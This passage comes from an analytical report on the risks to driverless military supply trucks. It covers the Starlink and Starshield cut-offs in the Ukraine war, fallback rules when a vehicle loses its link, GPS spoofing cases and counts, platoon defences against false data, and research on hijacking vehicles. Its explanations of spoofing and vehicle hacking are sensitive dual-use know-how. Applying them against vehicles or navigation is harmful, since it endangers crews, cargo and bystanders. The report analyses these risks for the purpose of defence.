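Russian forces also came to rely on Starlink. They obtained terminals through third countries and activated them in other people's names, according to The Insider's *No connection*. By late 2025 they were putting terminals on attack drones. On 27 January 2026 a drone that the Russians reportedly steered over Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Ukraine then worked with SpaceX to block Russian access to the network.

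Accounts of the cut-off differ on the date because it came in steps:

- By 31 January, terminals were losing their connection when they moved fast. The Insider puts the threshold at 90 km/h, while TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* cites roughly 75 to 90 km/h.
- On 2 February, the Ukrainian defence minister, Fedorov, announced a "whitelist". Owners would have to register their terminals, and unregistered ones would lose service.
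- On 5 February, SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis from a Warsaw research centre.

The speed limit targeted aircraft. Small cargo robots are much slower than 75 km/h, so the whitelist, not the speed limit, cut their links.

Most Russian ground robot units had to go back to radio control, according to The Insider, and their robots then regularly lost the signal in low ground. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian research and production centre, admitted that the use of ground robots had declined. The cut-off was probably not the only reason, since The Insider also mentions military bureaucracy and commanders who were afraid of losing expensive machines. Some pro-Russian sources separately reported disruptions to robot supply runs. Russia kept using ground robots, however, and Ukraine claims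 to have hit thousands of them in 2026.

The cut-off's effect on the wider battlefield is harder to assess. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, called it a "disaster" for Russia and wrote that assaults had stopped in many areas, TWZ reported. Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defence minister, said it had not affected the intensity or effectiveness of Russia's drone troops. Both men had an obvious reason to favour their own side. Russian pro-war bloggers had little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, so the fact that their accounts were closer to Beskrestnov's gives his some support. One of them, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to the level of 2022.

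Ukrainian General Staff figures are limited evidence that the cut-off reduced Russian attacks. The General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February, but the fall began three days before SpaceX cut off the terminals. Russian attacks averaged around 180 a day in January and February, so 1 February appears to have been an unusually busy day. By one calculation, Ukrainian forces also retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, and NATO officials credited the cut-off. The Insider notes that Ukraine had also moved large contingents to the area, and cites a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres for part of it.

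Russia began to adapt within days. On 9 February Beskrestnov announced that the Russians were delivering large numbers of terminals for their own Yamal and Express satellites, according to OSW. These terminals are a poor substitute for Starlink in controlling vehicles. Yamal satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. The dish also needs careful aiming, so it is of little use on a cart crossing rough ground. Russian soldiers complained that even wind or snow could shift the bulky dish and break the connection.

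Other Russians tried to get back onto the whitelist, which exposed them to deception. A Ukrainian hacker group set up fake registration services on the messaging app Telegram and said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. The Ukrainian defence ministry confirmed the operation.

The whitelist also cut off some Ukrainian users. A soldier told Politico that military terminals that units had not yet registered lost service in some places, and the ministry was updating the list only once a day. Beskrestnov said this caused no serious problems because most users had registered in time. Even so, an army that asks a provider to block enemy terminals has to keep an accurate list of its own terminals.

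### When Ukraine lost service

Later in 2026, restrictions affected Ukraine's own military accounts, which had been exempt from the speed limit since February. These accounts belong to Starshield, a secure military version of Starlink that uses the same satellites and is under US government control. On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian units began losing the connection to moving drones.

Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian defence outlet, gives reports of this happening at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) puts the threshold above 160 km/h at first, then at 60 to 80 km/h the next day, before it rose again. According to Militarnyi, it rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Different units may have met different limits at different times.

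Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, which does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone technology department of a Ukrainian charity, suspected political pressure but thought a software fault was also possible.

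By 24 October Ukraine was reporting normal service again after more than a week of disruption (Cirrone, 2026, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*). The limits were back by 12 November, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky says that SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed "some kind of technical issue", but he does not believe that explanation (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). He was still complaining of limits on 24 November (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*).

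If even its country's president can't establish whether a dead terminal is the result of a fault or a decision, a crew will struggle to know how to respond. Waiting may be sensible during a fault, but it achieves nothing if somebody has withdrawn the service, and the crew then needs another link.

The October limits probably had little direct effect on small ground robots, which are too slow to reach them. EconoTimes' *Zelenskyy Says Starlink Cap Affects Some Drone Intercepts and Deliveries* (2026) reports Zelensky as saying that a 70 km/h limit was impeding some supply deliveries to military positions, but those deliveries may have gone by air. A heavy truck on a good road can reach 70 km/h, so a limit at that speed could disconnect it.

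A provider can also let a service lapse without blocking anyone. Sources cited by Militarnyi say Ukraine's current Starshield contract, which Germany pays for, runs to April 2027. A Ukrainian diplomat says in The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026) that Kyiv is urgently seeking talks on a new contract. One large Ukrainian arms maker is reconsidering its reliance on Starlink, but every alternative has massive drawbacks, according to Altman's *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (2026).

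### What the alternatives cost

Each of the four kinds of link that Ukrainian crews use solves one problem and brings another. Since losing Starlink, Russian units have had to rely much more on the other three:

| Link | Main advantage | Cost in range or reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Works far beyond the horizon | Often slow at the front; exposed to outages and to the provider's decisions |
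| Direct radio | Needs no outside provider | Short range; fails behind hills and buildings and in ditches; easier to jam |
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio jamming does not affect it | Reaches only as far as the cable, which can break |
| Aerial relay | Carries a radio link over obstacles | Fails if the relay aircraft is lost; still uses radio |

Distance limits direct radio more than it limits the other links. The mostly Chinese civilian radios that Russian soldiers use on parts of the front need repeaters beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. Those figures may not hold for robot controls, which also have to carry video, but repeaters extend range in the same way for both. Russian forces try to chain repeaters into a mesh, a network in which each one passes on signals for the others. Ukraine can destroy these repeaters, and its drone operators have been hitting the antennas of such chains near Pokrovsk.

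Russian crews also send small Mavic quadcopters to escort their ground robots. Kyrylo Mykhailov, a military expert quoted by The Insider, warns that interceptor drones can bring down airborne relays. A supply run that needs an aircraft overhead can therefore fail even if nobody attacks the ground robot. As a last resort, some Russian operators stay near the robot, which keeps the link short but exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to protect them from.

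An obvious solution is to fit vehicles with two kinds of link, as Ukrainian manufacturers already do. The Droid TW 12.7, an armed robot, has both Starlink and a mobile phone connection. A second link helps most when the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A direct radio and an aerial relay may both fail near the same jammer, but a satellite outage doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable. The extra equipment also costs money, adds weight and uses battery power.

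### Stop, return or carry on

If every link fails, the vehicle follows its fallback behaviour. Suppose a truck loses its last link 12 kilometres into a 20-kilometre ammunition run, with enemy drones overhead. It can stop, return the way it came or carry on.

Stopping is the simplest choice because the truck doesn't need a map or its position to do it. Operators also know roughly where to look for it, and a driverless vehicle full of ammunition doesn't keep moving unsupervised. Stopping may well be the best option after a brief fault on a quiet road. Under fire, however, a stationary truck is an easy target, it may block the vehicles behind it, and the enemy may capture its cargo.

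Losses in Ukraine show that a stopped robot may have little time before it is hit. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived an average of two sorties, and Rivero writes that Russian drones destroy most Ukrainian ground robots. Those losses include robots that were hit while moving, so they don't show how much stopping adds to the risk. Recovering a stranded robot takes another trip through the same danger. Ukraine's 93rd Mechanized Brigade has fitted some robots with towing equipment, which spares soldiers that trip.

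Returning makes most sense if the cause is local. The truck has just driven the road behind it, and its link worked there a few minutes ago. It may only need to reverse out of a dip or away from a jammer to regain contact, and then a person can decide what to do. Retreating does not restore the link during a worldwide outage or a deliberate cut-off. It also leaves the soldiers ahead without ammunition, and an enemy could turn away one delivery after another with only a jammer. A large truck may also be unable to turn on a narrow road, and it could meet the rest of its convoy coming the other way.

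Carrying on is the only one of the three options that gets the ammunition delivered, and it works regardless of why the link failed. It requires a truck that can drive itself, which most of the carts now in Ukraine cannot do. It is also dangerous because nobody can correct an order that has become wrong. The bridge ahead may be gone, or the soldiers may have moved. The Insider describes a front where friendly and enemy positions are often intermingled, so a truck following an hour-old plan there could deliver its ammunition to the enemy.

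The right choice also depends on what the vehicle costs and what it carries. The Insider calculates that the compensation Ukraine pays for one dead soldier, about $340,000, would buy and deploy around 35 robots, at slightly less than $10,000 each. An army can afford to risk a cart at that price with a load of water, but it would be much more reluctant to risk a 15-tonne truck full of ammunition.

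The decision to abandon a vehicle also depends on whether it is carrying a wounded soldier, who would be abandoned with it. In November 2025 a Ukrainian evacuation robot hit a mine and drove another 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel, with the casualty alive in an armoured capsule. Six earlier attempts to rescue him had failed, with the loss of six robots. A rule to stop after serious damage might suit a cargo run, but here it would have left him stranded.

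Designers can combine several rules for a lost link in one trip. A truck could wait for a minute in case the fault clears, then back up to where it last had contact, and carry on only if staff approved that in advance for the cargo and the stretch of road. But an enemy who watches enough trips can learn the pattern and provoke the response that suits him. Varying the rules between trips would make this harder but would also make the trucks less predictable for the soldiers working around them.

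### Would more autonomy solve the problem?

Losing the control link should matter much less to a truck that can drive itself. The Ukrainian robot on the laser-scanned route did not need a steady stream of commands that an enemy could interrupt. Vehicles that drive themselves also send less video, which would have relieved the overloaded network in the Navy's April 2025 tests. Better onboard driving is probably the most useful single improvement against the kind of jamming that stops remotely driven carts.

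Autonomy may not keep a fleet moving when the link fails. Two dozen boats in the Navy's autonomous vessel programme ended up adrift when Starlink failed. Reuters does not explain why they stopped. The software may have been unable to continue, or the Navy may have set the boats to stop as a precaution during a test. In the second case, the boats could have continued but were not permitted to, and an army may well impose a similar restriction on a truck full of ammunition.

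Autonomy reduces the need for a control link more on some parts of a route than on others. If a truck drives itself for all but the last 500 metres of a 20-kilometre run, it needs remote driving for only 2.5 per cent of the distance. However, those 500 metres are likely to be the closest to the enemy, where jamming is often strongest. A truck that also drove itself through the final approach would still need a link to receive any change of plan. It would also need a way to determine its position, and an enemy can jam satellite positioning as well as the control link.

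The experts quoted by The Insider do not expect ground robots to stop needing communications soon. Mykhailov thinks the robots will depend more on batteries and communications as they take over more of the dangerous work. An analyst from CIT, a group that tracks the war, says robots at the front become less effective without a reliable control channel. Both were speaking about fleets that people mostly steer remotely, so their views apply less to trucks that can finish a run alone. Losing the link would more often leave such a truck following an outdated order than stop it immediately.

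## False positions and false messages: spoofing

Spoofing deceives a receiver with a false signal or message. A spoofed satellite receiver keeps reporting a position, but a wrong one, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has no position. A false message from another truck in the convoy can mislead a truck in much the same way.

### How a receiver works out its position

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up and constantly broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled, and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect. Receivers have cheap clocks, so they need a fourth satellite to work out the clock error as well. For each satellite *i*, the receiver has one equation:

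**ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b**

Here ρᵢ is the measured range, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. There are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so four satellites are enough.

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second. If the receiver's clock is one microsecond fast, every range is about 300 metres too long. The receiver can remove this error because it is the same in every equation. But if the timing of only one satellite's signal is wrong by a microsecond, only that range is wrong, and the calculated position moves, possibly by hundreds of metres. With four satellites the receiver could not detect the error, because the equations would still have a solution. With five or more it can check whether the ranges are consistent. That check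 detects a single faulty satellite, but not a set of false signals that are consistent with each other.

Outsiders can imitate open civilian signals because their format is public, which is what allows any company to make a receiver. Most of these signals also carry nothing that proves where they came from. The real ones are faint by the time they reach the ground: ICAO's *GNSS vulnerability*, a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, gives their weakness at the antenna as the reason they are open to interference. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite system, is the general term for GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts.)

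### The RQ-170 and the Texas trials

The best-known claim of GPS spoofing came from Iran. In December 2011, Iranian state television showed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged losing the aircraft. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had given the drone false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed the loss on a malfunction.

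Only the drone's loss and capture are established. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the cause. American military aircraft can normally use encrypted signals, which makes the Iranian account harder to believe, but nobody has said publicly which signals this drone relied on that day.

Two trials by the University of Texas are much better documented. In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys tested a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The drone was holding its height when the team's false signals made it behave as if it had risen. It descended, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. In 2013 the team tested a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's agreement. The bridge instruments falsely showed the yacht drifting off its line. When the crew corrected for the drift, the yacht turned onto a wrong course, but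 the chart still showed it on the right one and no alarm sounded.

Both trials used civilian receivers, and the people in charge of each vehicle cooperated. The yacht is the more useful case for driverless trucks because it went the wrong way despite having a crew and a working compass.

### Aircraft over the Baltic

The largest official count of recent interference concerns airliners. Aircraft broadcast their position along with a code for how reliable it is, so authorities can see where satellite navigation is failing. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reports counts that six countries around the Baltic made from these broadcasts. The number of affected flights rose from 23,438 in January 2025 to 41,282 in April. Their share of all flights rose from about 7.5 per cent in May 2024 to 27.4 per cent in April 2025.

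Those figures do not separate jamming from spoofing. The paper's only separate count of spoofing is far smaller, at 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025. A single transmitter at Rostov, in southern Russia, deceived all of them, and their broadcasts showed them circling Rostov. The six countries also had data on flights spoofed from Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and Soltsy but gave no totals, so 293 is a minimum. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Baltic authorities were seeing a rapid increase in spoofing, and that the Estonian regulator put the share of flights with some disruption at 85 per cent (Seputyte, Tammik and Eglitis, 2025).

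The trend since then is mixed. Latvia's aviation agency cautiously reported an improvement by May 2026, though incidents remained well above pre-2022 levels, according to bb.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). Finland's regulator recorded a rise that spring, according to Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*.

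The location of the transmitters is fairly well established. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the interference in Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania comes from Russian territory. ICAO's council gave Russia thirty days to report what it was doing about it and received no reply. Delegates at ICAO's assembly then agreed to condemn Russia, which has denied jamming, according to The Watch, a US military journal.

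The purpose of the interference is less clear. Traficom links it to what it calls Russia's self-protection jamming, meant to shield important sites. Humphreys agrees that much of the Russian activity belongs to the war in Ukraine, but he argues in *Interference in European Skies* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2025) that interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. A truck would get the same wrong position in either case, but the purpose matters for predicting where interference will occur, since purely defensive interference should stay near the sites it protects.

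### Ships in the Gulf

War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and ships in the Gulf soon had trouble with satellite navigation. On 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center warned of more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours, but did not separate jamming from spoofing (JMIC, 2026). The disruption affected about 1,100 ships in all, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Some appeared on tracking maps at airports, inland and over a nuclear power plant. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported that others falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

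False positions like these suggest spoofing, since a receiver that is only jammed would normally report no position. The maps are not conclusive, however, because ships broadcast their positions over a radio system called AIS, and a wrong position can come from either a deceived receiver or a false AIS broadcast. Press reports add to the confusion by calling all of these "jamming". When about 120 ships appeared on maps in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi in May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) attributed this to "signal jamming".

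Responsibility is also in dispute. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely culprits were Iran's neighbours, trying to protect themselves from Iranian strikes. He thought Iranian vessels in the strait might also be transmitting. If his first explanation is right, air defences unintentionally disrupted many of the ships, and an army's air defences could do the same to its own supply trucks. Ukrainian crews already lose control links to jammers on their own side.

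By 3 May the interference was sporadic and lower than in March, according to a later notice from the same centre, JMIC (2026). The most recent official figures are in the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships. By 28 August UKMTO had received 618 reports of interference that year, but only 24 in the last 30 days. However, tracking data from the last seven days contained 26,358 anomalous positions. One ship can produce many of these, and crews may not report a problem they have grown used to, so neither number shows how many ships were affected. At that point UKMTO considered missiles and drones a greater concern than electronic disruption.

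### Keeping the two apart in the counts

In its annual safety report, the airlines' association IATA (2026) counts jamming and spoofing separately. Reports of jamming were 67 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of GPS spoofing were 193 per cent higher. The report's summary does not include the underlying numbers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a list of the most affected airspaces and marks those with spoofing. EASA (2026) treats unreliable position codes from many aircraft in one area as a sign of jamming, and successive positions from an aircraft that imply a physically impossible speed as a sign of spoofing. It checks both against crew reports. On 25 November 2026 the seven-day list had 43 airspaces, six of them marked for spoofing, including the Emirates, which ranked second. The Baltic airspaces of Warsaw, Helsinki, Tallinn, Vilnius and Riga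 were listed without a spoofing mark, though Tallinn had one on the 30-day list.

| Count | Place and period | Jamming | Spoofing | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Worldwide, 2025 against 2023 | Up 67% | Up 193% | – |
| ICAO | Baltic region, January to April 2025 | – | – | 122,607 flights |
| ICAO | Rostov transmitter, November 2024 to February 2025 | – | 293 flights | – |
| EASA | Most affected airspaces, seven days to 25 November 2026 | – | 6 airspaces | 43 airspaces |
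| JMIC | Gulf and Hormuz, 24 hours to 10 March 2026 | – | – | More than 600 events |
| UKMTO | Red Sea, Gulf and Gulf of Oman, 2026 to 28 August | – | – | 618 ship reports |

These rows measure different things, so sums and ratios across them are not meaningful. Reporting rules also affect the figures. Under EASA's guidance, European airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety but should report every spoofing event. Where airlines follow this guidance, jamming will look rarer than it is. Reporting rules could also explain part of the faster growth in IATA's spoofing figure, but a near tripling in two years is hard to explain by reporting rules alone.

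### How far this carries over to trucks

An airliner ten kilometres up is in direct view of transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, but hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth hide them from a truck on the ground. The fact that a quarter of flights over the Baltic lose reliable positions therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of trucks on Latvian roads would. Near a front line the transmitters are much closer, so trucks are less shielded from them.

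Trucks also have more ways to notice a false position than ships or aircraft do. Wheel sensors measure distance travelled by counting rotations, and inertial sensors estimate movement separately. A truck can also compare its camera and lidar data with a stored map, and the map alone rules out many positions, such as the middle of a lake. The Ukrainian robot on the laser-scanned route had a map detailed enough for this comparison. The yacht in the Mediterranean had no landmarks to check its position against, and its crew trusted the chart.

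Each of these sensors has its own weaknesses. Wheels slip in mud, so wheel sensors overstate the distance travelled. Inertial estimates drift. Snow and dust blind cameras, and shelling can change a road so much that it no longer matches the map. Bad weather on a muddy track could make several of these sensors less accurate at once.

How the software combines the sensors matters as much as how many there are. Navigation systems usually blend satellite positions with inertial measurements, using the satellite positions to correct inertial drift. EASA lists errors in these blended positions among the symptoms of spoofing in aircraft. A truck's software has to compare the satellite position with the inertial estimate before using one to correct the other. If it makes the correction first, a false satellite position corrupts the estimate needed for the comparison.

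The effects may also outlast the interference. ICAO's paper warns that they can persist until an aircraft reaches its destination, and it cites an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam that was spoofed twice, near Smolensk and Rostov, before it entered European airspace. A truck whose receiver did not recover outside the affected area would have to finish its run using its other sensors.

The danger of a false position depends on how the vehicle is driven. A person steering a cart by video can see the ground, so a false position mostly just misplaces a marker on a map, though in the dark or on featureless ground the operator may well follow the marker. In a leader-follower convoy, the human driver in front would probably notice a wrong turn. A truck following waypoints alone has no driver or operator to notice the error. Designers who use autonomy to get around jammed links therefore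 make the truck more dependent on its position estimate.

Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, argue that GPS spoofing is not a safety-critical problem for road vehicles, because they use radar, cameras and lidar to avoid collisions. This is a good argument about collisions, but it doesn't address the risk that spoofing could make a supply truck deliver its fuel to the wrong place without a collision.

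### A worked check

Suppose a truck compares its satellite positions with its wheel sensors once a minute. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

- The wheels record 600 metres in 60 seconds, or 10 metres per second.
- The two satellite positions, one at the start of the minute and one at the end, are 780 metres apart along the road.
- The wheel measurement can be wrong by 2 per cent, which is 12 metres.
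- Each satellite position can be wrong by 10 metres, which makes 20 metres for the two.

If everything is working normally, the two distances should differ by no more than 12 + 20 = 32 metres. They differ by 180 metres, so the truck should stop relying on the satellite position. The ships near Abu Dhabi would have failed a simpler test, because their signals gave a speed of nearly 50 knots while their positions did not change.

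A displacement of less than 32 metres would pass, which might be harmless on an open road but serious at a narrow bridge. The 2 per cent allowance grows with distance, reaching 400 metres over a full 20-kilometre run, so wheel sensors alone cannot confirm a position for long. The truck needs to recognise a mapped landmark from time to time, such as a junction or a building, and restart the count from there.

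The check shows that the sensors disagree but not which one is at fault, since wheels spinning in mud could also record too much distance. If the designers set the limit too tight, the truck will reject good positions and perhaps stop needlessly within reach of enemy drones, but if they set it too loose, the truck will accept bad ones. Even when the check works, the truck must navigate without satellite positioning, so detected spoofing has about the same effect as jamming.

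### Signed and encrypted signals

Europe's Galileo satellites give civilian receivers partial protection against spoofing. Since July 2025, Galileo has operationally provided a cryptographic signature with its navigation data. Only receivers with the right software can check the signature, which confirms that the data came from Galileo and has not been altered. But receivers also use signal arrival times to calculate their position, and the signature does not prove that a signal arrived when it should have. The United States launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, in August 2025, partly to test a comparable scheme for GPS.

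Military GPS encrypts the ranging signal itself, so an outsider without the secret key cannot generate a new signal that a properly keyed receiver would accept. This is the obvious choice for the US Army's heavy trucks, but somebody has to load and protect the keys, and a captured driverless truck has nobody aboard to destroy them. A cheap Ukrainian cart is unlikely to carry such a receiver. Encryption also does not stop jamming, so the trucks still need another way to navigate.

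Civil aviation has reached a similar conclusion about relying on several methods. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. For the next three years it relies mostly on procedures, monitoring and older ground-based radio beacons, because new equipment cannot reach every type of aircraft quickly. The plan leaves better receivers for later, with a proposed requirement that they recover once an aircraft leaves the affected area. Experts have also begun to study multi-element antennas, which can reduce interference from particular directions.

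An army fitting new driving kits to old trucks can build in the checks from the start. But trucks have no equivalent of the beacons that aircraft use, so they have to rely on the map and the sensors instead. Airliners cope with interference largely because they have other systems and two pilots. Latvia's aviation agency cites those other systems when it says that flights remain safe.

### Protecting a convoy from false data

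Vehicles that drive close together in a platoon can compare their measurements. *Secure Platooning of Autonomous Vehicles Under Attacked GPS Data* (He, Hashemi and Johansson, 2020) uses this to find a vehicle with a false GPS position. Each vehicle has a GPS position and measures the gap to the vehicle in front by radar or camera. The difference between two neighbours' GPS positions should match the measured gap.

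If no measurement is wrong by more than μ and neither vehicle's position has been falsified, the distance between two vehicles' GPS positions can differ from the gap measured by radar by at most 3μ, because the comparison uses two GPS positions and one radar measurement. With μ at 2 metres, the limit is 6 metres. If radar measures a gap of 40 metres but GPS puts the vehicles 65 metres apart, the difference is 25 metres, so one of the two positions is false. If one of the vehicles also fails the comparison with its other neighbour, that vehicle has the false position. A second test compares each vehicle's GPS position with the position predicted from its earlier movement. The platoon then discards the false data.

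He and colleagues prove that the remaining errors in position and spacing stay within fixed limits. They assume that only one vehicle's GPS is under attack, that attackers have not falsified the radar or camera readings, and that every vehicle knows the maximum size of the ordinary errors. The settings must also satisfy certain inequalities.

The method was tested only in simulation, with five vehicles over 100 runs. Under a conventional method, false data for the third vehicle put the platoon in the wrong order 179 times on average. With the defence, the platoon identified that vehicle at the second time step and settled into formation. The false reading was three times the true one, so it was easy to spot.

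The assumption that only one truck is spoofed is the hardest to accept for a military convoy. Interference of the kind seen in the Baltic and the Gulf affects many receivers at once. If every truck's reported position shifted 200 metres in the same direction, the distances between those positions would still match the gaps measured by radar, and comparing the two would not reveal the shift. Each truck would need to check its reported position against its own movement or a map.

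Lyons and colleagues deal with false messages instead. In their platoon, each vehicle tells the one behind how hard it is accelerating or braking, so that the follower can react early. The follower's acceleration has two parts:

**acceleration = part based on its own sensors + part based on the message**

The danger is a message that makes the follower speed up when it should be slowing down. The method therefore limits how much acceleration a message can add. If the follower gets too close, it ignores messages and brakes as hard as it can. The limits are set for the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and a proof shows that no rear-end collision follows even if the false messages are never detected. A separate detector checks messages against sensor measurements. When they don't match, the follower switches to its own sensors, and the platoon can move the vehicle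 sending the false messages to the back, where no other vehicle relies on its messages.

This proof holds even if every message link is false at once, which is much stronger than allowing one victim, but it still assumes that the onboard sensors have not been deceived. Lyons and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that deceiving a lidar takes a device close to the vehicle, which is difficult in practice. That is reasonable for a motorway but less so for a road where an enemy can already lay mines. The proof also assumes that all vehicles have the same known braking limits and brake at a constant rate, and it ignores delays in the brakes. In the simulations every vehicle could brake at 0.8 g, which is good for a car on dry asphalt and too much to expect from a loaded truck on a wet track. An army could use lower figures, but it would have to know them for each truck, load and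 surface.

Lyons and colleagues simulated eleven vehicles driving at 90 km/h with 6-metre gaps while all their incoming messages were false. They ran three types of false message 1,000 times each, and every run ended with an emergency stop. Their method had no collisions in these runs. Two versions of an existing predictive controller completed the emergency stop safely in 0 to 54 per cent of runs, depending on the version and the type of message. A third rival always failed during the emergency stop, though its designers had not intended it for such stops.

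Lyons and colleagues also tested their method outside simulation, on four scaled-down robot cars. The cars drove half a metre apart at about one metre per second and communicated over Wi-Fi. With the detector switched off, false messages changed the gap between the first two cars but did not make them collide. When it was on, the cars detected the false messages within a few seconds and reorganised themselves. This is useful evidence that the method works with real sensors and delays, but small robots don't behave much like trucks carrying 15 tonnes of fuel.

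Trucks in military convoys usually drive much more than 6 metres apart, so that one explosion does not hit two of them. The longer gap gives a follower more time to brake, which makes a false message about braking less dangerous. But the truck in front may disappear round a bend or into dust, leaving the follower with no sensor reading to compare with the message, and neither paper tests that case.

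Both proofs concern the spacing between vehicles, not their route. If the lead truck accepts a false position and takes the wrong road, the rest of the convoy will follow it and keep the correct spacing.

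## Hijacking: taking command of a vehicle, and how far software can prevent it

In hijacking, an unauthorised party gains the power to command the vehicle. A convoy that follows a spoofed lead truck onto the wrong road has not been hijacked, because it is still carrying out its owner's orders. By this definition, the Iranian account of the RQ-170 describes spoofing, since it says the drone was following its own instructions to fly home but had been given a false position.

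Spoofing and hijacking can overlap. An outsider who gets a truck to accept one forged route change has spoofed a message. If the outsider can keep sending orders that the truck carries out, they have hijacked it, whatever method they used. Someone who logs in with an operator's stolen password has also hijacked the truck, even though its software is working properly and every order is correctly formatted.

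Physical capture differs from hijacking because soldiers who tow away a stranded cart have its cargo and radio but may be unable to drive it. Capture can still lead to hijacking, because it gives an enemy time to study the software and look for stored keys.

Nearly all the public evidence on hijacking comes from tests in which researchers or invited specialists tried to break into a vehicle. These tests are good evidence of what a skilled attacker can do, but not of how often an enemy succeeds in war.

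### Cars and heavy trucks

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego connected a computer to the internal network of an ordinary car and were able to override the driver and disable the brakes. In 2011 the same group took control of an unmodified car from a distance, answering the objection that anyone with physical access to a car could simply cut the brake hoses. Seffers and Ackerman report in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability* that attackers could reach the car's network remotely in four ways.

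In the best-known demonstration, from 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over some functions of a Jeep from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to correct the fault.

These studies showed that an intruder could enter a car through a minor component, such as the entertainment system, and then affect its driving. Carmakers had designed the internal networks when nobody outside the car could reach them, so the components accepted each other's messages without checking where they came from.

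Heavy trucks had much the same problem. In 2016 a University of Michigan team connected to the internal network of a large truck, made it accelerate against the driver's wishes and disabled its engine brake. The team needed physical access, as in the first car study. In 2024, researchers at Colorado State University slowed a moving truck over a wireless link after breaking into its electronic logging device, an add-on that records drivers' hours. They also warned that such an attack might spread from truck to truck.

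A military truck may not carry a logging device, but the US Army's self-driving kit is also added to an older vehicle. The kit must be able to steer, accelerate and brake, so an attacker who took it over could control the truck without finding another weakness in it.

### What official testers found

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions. Its report for fiscal 2018 covered two new versions of the Stryker, a crewed, eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. One had a 30 mm cannon and the other could fire Javelin missiles by remote control. Both had exploitable cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and "adversaries" had degraded some of their capabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities were older than the new weapons, so other Strykers probably had them too.

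The report did not name the adversaries. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, took the wording to mean that the attacks had happened outside testing. Trevithick (2020), in *Army Hires Company To Develop Cyber Defenses For Its Strykers*, thought Russian forces in Europe were a more likely explanation than American troops playing the enemy in training. A test team seems at least as likely, since the report is about tests, and the following year's edition attributes its findings on Stryker vulnerabilities to "government testing". The attacks degraded some capabilities, but there is no public evidence that anyone took control of a Stryker. In November 2020 the Army gave Shift5 $2.6 million to develop a prototype protection kit.

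The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2018 that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers had routinely found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Some systems still had the default passwords from their commercial software. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

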